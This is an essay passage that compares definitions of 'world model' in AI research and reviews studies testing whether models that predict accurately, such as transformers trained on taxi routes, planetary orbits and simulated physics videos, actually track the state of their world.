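The paper is less clear about whether a Predictor counts as a world model. It refers to an "L1 world model", where L1 is the Predictor level, and allows that level's transition model to work with or without actions. Elsewhere, it reserves "world model" for models that can answer questions about interventions. The strict version of the view therefore goes further than the paper's wording by requiring a model to meet the Simulator conditions before it can be called a world model.

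Current systems have difficulty meeting this requirement. The PAN Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence tested leading models in *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), which adopts Xing and colleagues' definition. The team gave each model a starting scene and several different multi-step instructions, and had a vision-language model judge whether the generated futures followed them. It also chained many rounds together to measure how the output degraded, and had a language-model planner choose actions based on the simulated results. The models struggled to follow instructions, especially those that changed the environment rather than the agent, and all of them had difficulty over long sequences. Planning improved significantly only with models whose simulations showed the meaningful consequences of actions, and good image quality alone was not enough.

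There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. The team's own model, PAN, was the most balanced performer, and one of the long-sequence scores measures how smoothly objects move where one round joins the next. That score penalises frozen scenes and sudden jumps, but a video in which objects move smoothly to the wrong place could still score well.

### Other places to draw the line

Wang and colleagues also propose a ladder, but theirs grades claims about models. A *plausible* model correctly tracks some task-relevant feature of the world over time, such as where objects are, and the tester should report how the error grows with each step ahead. A *controllable* model also predicts different futures for two actions whenever their true effects differ, and the predicted difference must match the real one in data the model has not seen. Producing a different-looking video when the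 prompt changes is not enough. An *actionable* model changes a decision and leads to a better result than the same controller achieves with the same computing budget but without the model.

They set a low threshold for calling something a world model. Under their general definition, it must predict how task-relevant aspects of an environment evolve, with actions as an optional input. They separate whether something is a predictive model from how much anyone has shown it can do, because they think the field has too often accepted realistic pictures as proof of both.

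The top rung is an awkward minimum requirement because whether a model reaches it depends on more than the model. Suppose a simple policy always leaves the living room through the kitchen. When the door from the kitchen to the hall is shut, consulting a correct transition model raises the chance of reaching the dock from 0 to 0.81, so the model is actionable. When all the doors are open, the policy alone already has a 0.81 chance, so the same model adds nothing and is not actionable.

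*WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) sets a much higher bar. The project catalogues 270 models, many of them video and 3D generators, and its team wanted a principled way to tell which are world models. They define a generative world model as one that maintains a persistent state of the environment, changes that state in response to interventions, and revises it when new observations arrive. A system that lacks any of the three abilities is a "foundational generative model", however convincing its output. Persistence can be tested. If someone shuts the kitchen door in the simulation, the door must still be shut when the simulated robot returns. If the camera then shows the door open, the model must update its record. This is a weaker demand than the one on an Evolver, which must also revise its rules.

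LeCun's formula takes in a new observation at every step, so it already allows this kind of revision. But Tian and colleagues' definition would exclude his own models because they never generate observations. That requirement seems reasonable for generative world models but too strict for world models in general, since MuZero plans well without generating observations.

Xing and colleagues define a world model by its purpose, which is to serve as a sandbox for thought experiments. They exclude the video generators Sora and Veo because these produce one fixed sequence, with no explicit state or action and no way to compare decisions. They also describe the goal as simulating "all actionable possibilities of the real world", which no finite model could do. If this were a minimum requirement, it would contradict their own examples, since they say that the Go program AlphaGo reasons with a known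 and "trivial" world model, namely the rules of the game. If the rules of Go are enough, then breadth is a goal for world models rather than a requirement.

The three faulty models of the flat show how much these criteria differ. For the last column, we assume that each model can also draw the camera images it predicts.

| Model of the flat | Action-conditioned formula | Predictor or Simulator | Plausible or controllable | Generative world model |
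|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Does not fit | Predictor | Plausible on the usual tour | No, because actions leave no trace |
| Forgetful | Fits | Predictor | Controllable one step ahead | No, because the state does not persist |
| Tireless | Fits | Predictor | Controllable for rooms but not for charge | No for charge, because driving leaves no trace on it |

The formula p(s′ | s, a) specifies only a model's inputs and output, so a function that took a state and an action and returned a random room would also fit it. The formula therefore cannot serve as a threshold without a condition on accuracy. The best one available is Wang and colleagues' requirement that predicted differences between the effects of actions match the actual differences.

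### What about the planets?

An astronomer's model of the solar system is a counterexample to the view that a world model must predict what actions do. It has a state (the positions, velocities and masses of the planets) and a transition rule (gravity), and astronomers can use it to predict the planets' positions centuries ahead. It has no actions, since nobody moves the planets. If the definition excludes this model for that reason, that seems a good reason to reject the definition.

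The objection assumes that an intervention has to be something the model's user can carry out. Chu and colleagues' sensitivity condition also covers changes of premise, and they count Newton's laws among world models. An astronomer can double the mass of Jupiter in the equations, or add a passing star, and calculate what would follow. Engineers add a term for thrust to the same equations and use them to steer spacecraft. The equations could be used to predict the effects of such interventions before anyone could carry them out. Chu and colleagues make a similar point about a weather emulator, which can be a Simulator without a planner.

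A printed almanac of planetary positions fails this test, and so does a purely geometric model that fits a separate set of circles to each planet's path. The geometric model may predict eclipses very well, but it contains no masses, so it cannot predict the effect of the passing star. The test distinguishes between cases that the objection alone groups together as "passive", and most astronomers would probably accept the distinction.

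V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, is a harder case because it first learned from about a million hours of unlabelled video with no record of actions. As the Calio overview explains, its developers then froze the video encoder and trained a new predictor on a much smaller set of robot recordings that did include actions. The combined system can plan by searching for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. The first model evidently learned a lot from video that was useful for acting, but before the second stage it could not predict what a given movement of the robot's arm would do.

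The fairest response is to tie the requirement to the domain the model is claimed to cover. If the domain includes actions or other interventions, the model must predict their effects. If it includes none, the transition rule reduces to p(s′ | s), and the model only needs to forecast the state accurately. People could exploit this by declaring their domain passive. For example, the maker of a traffic-video model could claim that it covers only watching traffic, but that claim would give a driver no reason to trust the model about what happens after turning the wheel.

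## Wider requirements, and the view that there are several kinds

If a model only has to perform well in the domain its makers claim for it, a model of one board game or one apartment can qualify as a world model. Some researchers think this standard is too low and add requirements about perception, memory and the range of data a model can handle. Others think looking for a single threshold is a mistake, because people use the term for several kinds of system.

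### OpenWorldLib's definition

*OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that runs video generators, 3D generators, reasoning models and robot controllers through a common interface. Its abstract also proposes a definition of a world model as a model or framework centred on perception, with interaction and long-term memory, for understanding and predicting the complex world. The introduction replaces "interaction" with "action-conditioned simulation" and requires the model to build internal representations from perception.

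A simple robot controller interacts with the world without predicting anything, so it could meet the first version's interaction requirement but not the second's. The second version is close to LeCun's formula, in which the previous state estimate serves as memory.

Most of the extra strictness comes from how the team applies the definition. They give the standard formulas for transitions, observations and rewards, then argue that many tasks fit these formulas without serving the core purpose of a world model, which is to learn from and interact with the real world. They exclude four tasks. Text-to-video generation lacks complex perceptual input. Code generation and web search usually lack multimodal input (several types of data, such as images and sound) and do not involve understanding the physical world. Avatar video, which animates a digital person, may have multimodal input and long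 interactions, but its main use is entertainment.

Excluding text-to-video generation is easy to defend because it usually lacks an action input, which the action-based view already requires. This is a better reason than the lack of perceptual input they cite. A video generator that also accepted a photo of the flat would have perceptual input, but if it produced the same clip whatever the robot did, it would not help the robot choose a route. Another model might be given the text "robot in the kitchen, door to the hall shut, half a charge, drive to the hall" and answer that the robot will still be in the kitchen with a quarter of a charge. It would have correctly predicted the effect of an action without perceiving anything.

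Zeng, Hua and colleagues could reply that a robot isn't given a typed description of the flat. A system in the real world has to work out the state from sensor data, and one that can't do this leaves the hard part to a person or another program. That is a good reason to give a robot perception, but the input a model needs depends on its domain, and in some domains a line of text can contain the entire state.

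### Chess and Python

Chess is one of those domains. A program that takes a position and a legal move and returns the next position is a perfect transition model of the game, though it has no camera and its world is not physical. It also needs very little memory. Zidan and colleagues explain that a model has to infer a hidden state from past observations only when it can't observe the full state. A chess position shows almost everything that matters, and the program stores the few facts that depend on earlier moves, such as whether castling is still allowed, with the position. The robot vacuum does need memory, because most of the doors are out of view. Memory is therefore part of state tracking in domains with hidden states, not a separate requirement for every world model.

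Zeng, Hua and colleagues cite the Code World Model when they exclude code generation. *CWM* (2025), a report from Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, describes this language model, which has 32 billion parameters. To create training data, the team ran more than 120 million Python functions and recorded the local variables, the values a function is working with, before and after each line. The variables are the observation and the line of code is the action. If "count" is 3 and the next line adds 1, the model should predict that "count" becomes 4. The team also used three million records of software agents editing files and running commands, along with the computer's responses.

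This is the familiar transition model, with lines of code as the actions. Its coverage is partial because the recordings leave out global variables and effects outside the program. The team reports a score of 94.3% on CruxEval Output, which tests whether a model can work out what short Python functions return, though a model might get the final value right after getting an intermediate one wrong. Visual input would not improve the model, however accurate it is.

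Zeng, Hua and colleagues are right that writing code isn't the same as modelling a world. A system can learn what code usually looks like without being able to predict what it does, a distinction Meta's team also makes. But Zeng, Hua and colleagues cite a model that Meta trained specifically to predict what code does.

A better defence of the exclusion relies on the word "world". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) uses the word to signal an ambition to learn knowledge that is useful across many environments and tasks, rather than to model one narrow system. By that standard, a model of chess alone is not a world model. However, being broad and being about the physical world are different requirements. The Code World Model covers a huge range of programs but nothing physical, while a model of one robot arm is physical but narrow. Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing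 model was neither broad nor physical, yet Zeng, Hua and colleagues credit the paper that presented it with introducing the concept. They also count video generation for games as world modelling, although designers can give a game any physics they like.

### Must a world model handle every sense?

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, states this restriction more openly. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the state of the physical world changes, built with finite computing resources. A footnote explains that "world model" is used to mean "physical world model". Excluding chess and Python by stipulation is acceptable, but it is not an argument that models of them cannot be world models.

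The team then adds three properties. A world model must be "omnimodal", able to handle data from every perceptual modality, not just text or vision. It must cope with data that arrive at different rates. It must also work from a local view of the world while events outside that view keep intervening, which is the usual problem of partial observation.

Omnimodality doesn't follow from the definition. If anything, finite computing resources are a reason to leave out senses a domain doesn't require. A blind person can have an excellent model of the flat, including which doors are open. The team's discussion of GraphCast is also hard to reconcile with this requirement. GraphCast is a weather model that predicts hundreds of atmospheric variables and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. It doesn't need speech or touch, yet the team accepts it as a structured scientific simulator.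 They deny that it is an "agentic" world model because it doesn't choose interventions, not because it lacks senses.

The team does, however, introduce these properties as those of a *universal* physical world model. A single sense often misses important facts. A camera may not show that a shut door is also locked, and a failing motor may sound wrong before it looks wrong. A model meant to cover everything physical would therefore need many types of data. Omnimodality is a sensible ambition for such a model, but far too strict as a minimum for calling something a world model. In a later passage on social systems, the team worries about diluting the term and proposes a much shorter list: an internal representation of the state, a model of how it changes over time and (where relevant) under intervention, and testable predictions. GraphCast and a model of chess could both meet those conditions.

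### Longer specifications

Several members of the OpenWorldLib team had already proposed a longer list. *Research on World Models Is Not Merely Injecting World Knowledge* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls for five components: interaction through many types of input and command, reasoning, long-term memory, an environment, and the generation of text, images, video, sound and 3D scenes.

The examples offered in support of the proposal are failures of current systems. A model shown a hand with six fingers may still count five. In a generated video, objects disappear when the camera moves left and then returns. An edited image has shadows that don't match the lighting. These failures are real, but a shorter list of requirements would catch all of them. The first system gets the state wrong, the second fails to preserve it, and the third breaks a law of its domain. None of these examples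 shows that a world model has to produce sound or 3D scenes.

Zeng, Zhu and colleagues want the environment component to include the physical world and also to be part of the world model, which is odd. If a flat were part of a robot's model of that flat, we could no longer ask whether the model was right about the doors. Their more practical suggestion, that developers generate varied simulated environments for training, does not have this problem.

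Zeng, Zhu and colleagues also respond to two objections. The first is that specialised systems perform better. They accept that a unified system may cost more to train, but argue that a specialised one is often limited by its training data, while a unified one provides a basis for transferring knowledge between tasks and for continued learning. The second objection is that a single framework would stifle variety. They answer that they want modules with standard interfaces, not one rigid network. Both replies are reasonable arguments for building such a system, but neither shows that a system with only four of the components has no world model, and they themselves call the proposal a design specification.

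Other checklists suit their authors' products. *ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026), a white paper from the company ARYA Labs, lists seven "canonical" requirements and concludes that the company's own system meets them all. The seven are state representation, prediction of changes, awareness of causes and physics, consistency over time, generalisation, the ability to learn and update, and usefulness for planning and control. The learning requirement would exclude a chess model with rules written by a programmer, even though its predictions are perfect. The ARYA system's physics constraints are also hand-coded, although other parts of the system learn.

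### Does it matter what the model is for?

Zidan and colleagues give a shorter list of three properties that distinguish a world model from a generic predictive model. A world model responds to actions, can simulate many steps, and makes predictions that serve a further purpose, such as planning or checking safety. The third property is about use, as is OpenWorldLib's reason for excluding avatar video.

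How a model is used is a poor guide to what it can do. A company might sell the same model of facial movement to a film studio and to a hospital that trains doctors to talk to patients. The two copies would make identical predictions, so it would be strange to call only the hospital's copy a world model. Excluding models used for entertainment would also be awkward because the field's best-known experiments involve games such as VizDoom, car racing and Othello.

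Zeng, Hua and colleagues' second reason is that avatar tasks have little to do with exploring or understanding the physical world, and so are not a primary focus. This is a sensible way to decide which tasks a software library should support. Avatar models may also represent little beyond a face and a voice, but that is a claim about ability, which researchers could test without considering who buys the videos.

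Purpose also determines which errors are serious. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of a video generator that produces plausible futures that don't match the robot's actions. It may fail as a world model for manipulation, though a film studio could still use it. The survey therefore favours a definition based on predictive function, at least for manipulation, rather than on architecture, type of data or training method.

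### Renderers, simulators and planners

The second response to the narrower definitions is to use several thresholds instead of one. World Labs sorts world models by what they output and sets a separate standard for each kind.

| Kind | Output | Standard | In the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Observations, as pixels for people to look at | Visual fidelity | A picture of the kitchen from the doorway |
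| Simulator | State, in a form that people and programs can use for calculations | Faithful geometry, physics and dynamics | The robot's room, the door positions and the charge after a drive |
| Planner | Actions, given an observation and a goal | No single quality named, but reliable action outside the laboratory is the aim | "Go through the bedroom" |

World Labs counts Google's Genie 3, which generates frames in response to a user's input, as a renderer. The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but fall apart if someone tries to drive through the city. A simulator's geometry and physics have to be more accurate, because architects and robot developers rely on them. Planners include vision-language-action models, which take images and instructions and output a robot's movements.

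This classification helps us decide how to test each system. It would be a mistake to criticise a film-making tool for failing to train robots, or to use it to train them because its films look good. But the classification doesn't explain why all three kinds should be called world models.

World Labs offers two explanations. One is that each kind outputs a different part of the loop between an agent and its environment. This is far too broad, since a webcam outputs observations and a thermostat outputs actions. The robot's rule of leaving by the nearest open door would also count as a planner, although it involves no forecast.

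The other explanation is that all three draw on the same knowledge of geometry, physics and dynamics. A model that can draw a cup from any angle ought, in principle, to be able to simulate a push and plan how a hand could pick the cup up. Yet World Labs also says that renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Many renderers are therefore not world models if the term requires this shared knowledge, and if it doesn't, we still need another criterion. World Labs does point to some evidence for shared knowledge in early robotics work, which uses a pretrained video generator as the basis for predicting both future frames and actions. But the additional training may have supplied part of what the generator lacked.

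The Shanghai team objects that the classification sorts outputs and leaves out the internal model that produces them. For example, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 generates video in one mode, predicts the effects of actions in another, and proposes actions in a third. The three categories therefore look more like tasks than kinds of model. World Labs might well agree, since it expects all three to merge into one system.

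### Dividing the field in two

*Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) divides work on world models into two kinds, building an internal representation of the world and predicting its future. Zidan and colleagues use much the same split in their overview of the field. The Shanghai team regards this as a difference of emphasis, since the strongest systems will need both. The team puts understanding first and treats prediction mainly as a way to test and refine that understanding.

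Zidan and colleagues also contrast task-specific world models with general-purpose ones. The task-specific models came earlier and usually learned from a single environment, for planning or control. DeepMind's original Genie is one of the newer, general-purpose models. It learned from unlabelled internet video to generate virtual worlds that a user can control. Both kinds can predict what actions do. They differ in breadth, which is no reason to set separate thresholds for calling them world models.

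Authors disagree about what a simulator is. Zidan and colleagues call the Genie models simulators, while World Labs classes Genie 3 as a renderer. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) compares generative models with traditional simulators and finds serious gaps in how precisely users can control the generative models, how much information about the state is available, and how easily anyone can verify the output. People who call a generative model a simulator are therefore partly describing what they hope it will become.

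The ambiguity matters in practice. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) distinguishes models that predict latent states, models that predict future frames from actions, and general video generators. None combines an action input, closed-loop use (where each result affects the next action) and easy comparison with a vision-language-action policy under one test. Researchers rarely score the first two with the standard measures of generation quality, and they rarely run video generators in a closed loop. A good result for a latent model is therefore weak evidence that a video generator would help a robot, even if headlines call both world models.

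A list of kinds records how people use the term well, but it explains that usage only if something connects the kinds. World Labs comes closest to providing that connection when it describes simulation as the backbone from which appearances and the consequences of actions can both be derived. The word "healthy" works in a similar way. It applies mainly to people, but we also call a diet healthy because it keeps people healthy, and a complexion healthy because it is a sign of health. On this account, a simulator is a world model in the main sense, a renderer is one if it shows what a simulated world would look like, and a planner is one if it uses a simulation to choose actions. A video generator with no persistent state behind its pictures would not qualify, nor would a policy that simulates nothing. So the most convincing version of the view that there are several kinds still needs a minimum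 requirement for the simulator.

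## Does accurate prediction show that a model tracks the state?

At a minimum, a simulator has to keep track of the state of its world. The easiest check is to measure how often the model predicts the next step correctly. This requires no access to the model's internal activity, and developers usually measure something similar already. If a high score were enough to show that a model tracks the state, the probes and edits that researchers used on Othello-GPT would be unnecessary.

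In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain why accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model tracks the state. They consider worlds, such as board games and street maps, that have a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Computer scientists call these deterministic finite automata. In such a world, a model that allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible history has captured the whole world, because any longer continuation is a chain of single steps. But this holds only if the model is perfect, and a model can be very close to perfect while carrying no information about the state.

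Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a "model" that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because the columns are so rarely full. A next-step score reflects only the part of the state that affects the next step, and here the disc counts almost never affect which moves are legal.

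### Two routes to the living room

The robot vacuum can illustrate a better test. Suppose that its wheels never catch on a sill and nobody moves the doors. The robot starts in the hall with a full charge and drives to the living room. Every route there uses half the charge, leaving enough for two more drives.

| History | State at the end | Drives that would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Through the kitchen, all doors open | Living room, half charge, all doors open | Kitchen; bedroom; kitchen then hall; kitchen then living room; bedroom then hall; bedroom then living room |
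| Through the bedroom, all doors open | The same | The same six |
| Through the bedroom, door between kitchen and hall shut | Living room, half charge, that door shut | The same, except "kitchen then hall" |

The camera sees all four doors along each route, so the model has the information it needs. When all the doors are open, both routes lead to the same state, and a model that tracks the state must allow the same continuations after both. If it allows "kitchen then hall" after one route but not after the other, it is treating one situation as two. Vafa, Chen and colleagues call the test for this error *sequence compression*.

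Shutting the door between the kitchen and the hall changes the state, so the model must predict different continuations when the door is shut than when it is open. This test is called *sequence distinction*. A next-step score can't show whether the model passes, because the robot can drive to the kitchen or the bedroom in every case, and the difference appears only after two steps.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem implies that if two states differ, some sequence of steps is possible from one and impossible from the other. (States that no sequence could separate count as a single state.) That sequence may be hard to find. For one pair of Connect Four boards, the shortest such sequence has four moves, but about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate the boards.

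To score distinction, the researchers take the shortest continuations that separate two states in the real world and compare them with those that separate the two histories according to the model:

recall = share of the real separating continuations that the model also treats as separating

precision = share of the model's separating continuations that really do separate the states

A model that failed to track the shut door would have a recall of 0 for the states in the table. When two histories end in the same state, no separating continuation exists, so the model passes only if its predictions also yield none. Language models give almost every continuation some tiny probability, so the researchers counted a step as allowed only if the model gave it a probability above 1%.

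### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied these tests to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on directions for taxi rides on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the network learned to predict the next direction. They generated the routes in three ways: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks.

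The networks did very well on the usual measures but much worse on the new tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from a network's activity in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Recall for different states | Valid trips without detours | Detours at 1% of turns | At 10% | At 50% |
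|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with imitated traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The researchers created a detour by replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still let the taxi reach its destination.

The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the directions from the random-walk network. Their method kept the intersections in their true places and used real streets wherever the directions allowed, but it still had to add physically impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they took correct directions and added errors at the network's own error rate. The map from those directions was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone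 cannot explain the distortions in the network's map.

This experiment shows that a trained network can predict almost every next turn correctly, and even contain a readable record of the current intersection, while treating most identical states differently. It is less clear how much harm this does. The network that produced the tangled map also performed best on detours. It failed to treat identical states alike half the time, yet 97% of its trips were still valid when half the turns were detours.

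The other two networks' performance collapsed, but they were trained only on efficient routes, and a detour takes the taxi where no efficient route would go. This narrow training data could explain much of their fragility. It also partly explains their low recall, since the data left out legal but roundabout turns. It does not explain the shortest-path network's low score for treating identical states alike, because the shortest way to a destination from a given corner doesn't depend on how the taxi got there.

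The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed the same tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, but the version trained on championship games failed both. Language models also did poorly on a test that used puzzles about seating three people in three chairs. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. The test, however, checked whether a model allowed the same further statements after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and GPT-4 scored only 21%. The best of the eight models scored 53%.

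### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

The tests so far examine a model on the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model learns a new task, using a method called an inductive bias probe. In the flat, we could label each possible state 0 or 1 at random, briefly retrain the model on a hundred histories labelled by their final state, and have it label others. If the model relies on the state, it should give a bedroom route the same label it learned for the kitchen route when both end in the same state. Repeating this with many random labellings shows which histories the model tends to group together.

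One test used a very small world, a line of five positions where the only moves are left, right and stay. The top predictions of a transformer trained on this world were always legal. But it scored only 0.48 for giving the same label to histories that ended in the same position, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

Next-step training may explain part of this. The three middle positions allow the same moves, so a network can predict legal moves without telling the positions apart. The networks confused positions with the same legal moves more often than positions with different ones.

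In the main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' positions. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

They then retrained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance:

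F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

To find the law that the network's answers followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers used the answers of a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

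In that comparison, the simple method was given the planet's mass, which the network could not have worked out from the positions because a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. But the researchers had included two correct force values from every test system in the retraining data, so within each system the network only had to learn the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better.

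The network therefore resembles the purely geometric model of the planets discussed earlier. This may not matter to someone who only wants to forecast undisturbed orbits, but the result counts against the claim that the network's good forecasts show it discovered gravity.

Some of the paper's other results are more favourable to prediction. A transformer pretrained on Othello moves could learn to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch. The pretrained transformer had evidently learned a good deal about the board, even though it scored no better than the untrained network on the inductive bias probe.

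### Inside and outside the training data

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked the same question about video in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video models on simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided, or fell in an arc. They gave each model three frames, enough to work out the balls' speeds, then had it generate the rest of the video and measured the speeds in the generated frames.

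A model trained on three million videos had an average error of 0.012 when predicting the motion of a ball rolling at constant speed, provided the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was close to perfect, since measuring the correct video itself gave an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the error was 0.427, and neither more data nor a larger model reliably reduced it.

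The models seemed to imitate the closest training example. A model trained only on fast balls made slow balls speed up. When the researchers added mirror-image videos to the training data, some slow balls reversed direction after the third frame, perhaps because the closest example was a fast ball moving the other way. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 tests.

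More varied data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues built scenes from four of eight types of object. People judged 67% of the generated videos of unseen combinations to be physically wrong when training covered only six of the 70 possible combinations, but only 10% when it covered 60. The models also handled speeds missing from the training data well if the gap in the training range was small. They had therefore done more than memorize videos, but they hadn't learned the law of inertia, because they still made slow balls accelerate for no reason.

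The largest of these models had only 456 million parameters. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten existing image-to-video models, several of them from 2026, though not Sora or Veo. Each model received a picture of a scene, such as a book about to slide into a can, and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and starting speed. The study then ran the same scene in a physics simulator, trying different values until the simulated motion matched the generated video. The match showed what gravity the video appeared to follow.

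The method's error for gravity was 3.6% on correct videos, while the best model's error was 73.5%. When a prompt asked for the Moon's gravity, about 1.6 m/s², that model (MiniMax-H3) produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s², slightly more than the Earth's. Ordinary image scores did not reflect the problem. A video that repeated the first frame beat all ten models on three measures of visual similarity to the correct video.

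This failure may come partly from difficulty with numbers in a prompt rather than with physics. A model could fail to use "1.6 m/s²" and generate the kind of fall most common in its training data. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their models only frames as input.

Prompts can also make a model look better than it is. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when an apple falls in a generated video, the model may have predicted the fall or may only be following the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested models on pairs of scenes with opposite outcomes, such as a fast book that knocks a can onto a shelf and a slower one that does not. When the prompts described the outcomes, the best model got both scenes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged. Without the descriptions, no model got more than 12%.

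Training can reduce these errors. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on simulated videos with known physical values, its gravity error on new types of interaction fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, depending on the version. That is a big improvement, but the model still simulates gravity poorly.

### Losing track over long sequences

A model may also track the state correctly at first and lose it later. The doors in the flat are easy to track because only the latest event at each door matters. But suppose the residents keep swapping the contents of two rooms. To know where the armchair is now, the robot has to follow it through every swap. Researchers call this kind of task permutation composition.

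There is a theoretical reason to expect transformers to have trouble with longer inputs. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and earlier work showed that such a network, with limited numerical precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that if TC⁰ differs from the class NC¹, as a standard conjecture says it does, the network cannot track every rearrangement of five objects over inputs of unlimited length. Trained networks learn shortcuts that work at the lengths used in training and fail on longer inputs.

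Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, studied the same limit in state-space models, an alternative to transformers whose name suggests they should be good at tracking state. They found that they could remove the limit with a small change that lets each input alter how the model updates its internal state. With this change, a single-layer network learned to compose permutations. The paper leaves open whether the design is practical for large language models.

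*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) made the task more like ordinary language-model training. It turned the rearrangements into code that moves variables around and sometimes prints them, and trained networks to predict the next token. Recurrent networks of a suitable type did very well, but transformers still failed.

Even networks that learn the task can learn it in different ways. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) reports that the mechanism a language model learns sometimes greatly affects how well it performs on long sequences. A good score on short sequences is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on long ones.

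The theoretical limit applies only to a network that answers in one pass. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in theory track any world with finitely many states, if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input. *Learning to Read Events* also tested this in practice, by giving ten models documents that described 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, and five solved at most one. Five documents is a small sample, but the gap between the models is large enough to take seriously.

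### Questions that the model does not know in advance

Most of these experiments test a model on one kind of question. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a system has learned enough about an environment to answer several kinds. In its procedure, WorldTest, a system first explores an environment with no time limit, goal or reward, and can reset the environment at any time. The researchers tell it what type of task will follow but not the specific question. They then set the question in a modified version of the environment and score only what the system does there.

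Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each. In the flat, the first task would be to pick the correct image to fill in a hidden part of the camera's view. The second would be to notice that a rule had changed and say when, for example if driving through a doorway began to use half a charge. The third would be to bring the flat into a specified arrangement.

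The researchers tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. They also used resets in all 43 environments, apparently to test their guesses, while Claude 4 Sonnet used none in 31 of them. The models also tended to keep applying a rule they had inferred earlier, even after detecting that the test contradicted it.

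The comparison favours people, though. The "human" score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, whereas each model had one attempt. People saw coloured grids, while the models read lists of colour names. A model could also lose points by exploring or planning badly, even if it tracked the state without difficulty.

### People's maps and newer models

Someone could object that people would fail some of these tests too. Many people who drive around their city without trouble would draw a terrible map of it, with streets at the wrong angles and whole districts missing. If an incoherent map showed that a system had no world model, these drivers would not have one either.

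This is a reasonable objection to relying on the reconstructed map of Manhattan, but it's less convincing against the other results. Drivers can do without the exact angle of a street, but they need to know how to get home from a familiar corner after reaching it by an unfamiliar route, which is close to what the compression test measures. A taxi driver who failed to complete almost a third of trips because of detours at one turn in a hundred would soon lose the job. Still, the taxi study did not test any drivers, so it doesn't show how coherent their knowledge is.

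Newer models may do better on some of these tests. The seating puzzles used GPT-4 and models of its generation, and AutumnBench used models that were current in 2025, so neither result measures what the models of 2026 can do. Three models have already managed 1,000 room swaps without a mistake in their final answers. Video models have not shown similar progress on physics. MiniMax-H3 and Cosmos3-Nano, both from 2026, had gravity errors of 74% and 82%.

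The taxi and orbit results show that a network can predict accurately without keeping a coherent record of the state. To know exactly what world the data came from, the researchers trained their networks from scratch. Better chatbots would not overturn these results, even if every model released next year both predicted accurately and kept a coherent record of the state.

### What result would settle the point

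A model can score high on next-step prediction without tracking the state. The Connect Four example proves this, and the taxi networks show that it also happens in practice. It is still unknown whether learning from a wide enough range of histories closes the gap between prediction and state tracking.

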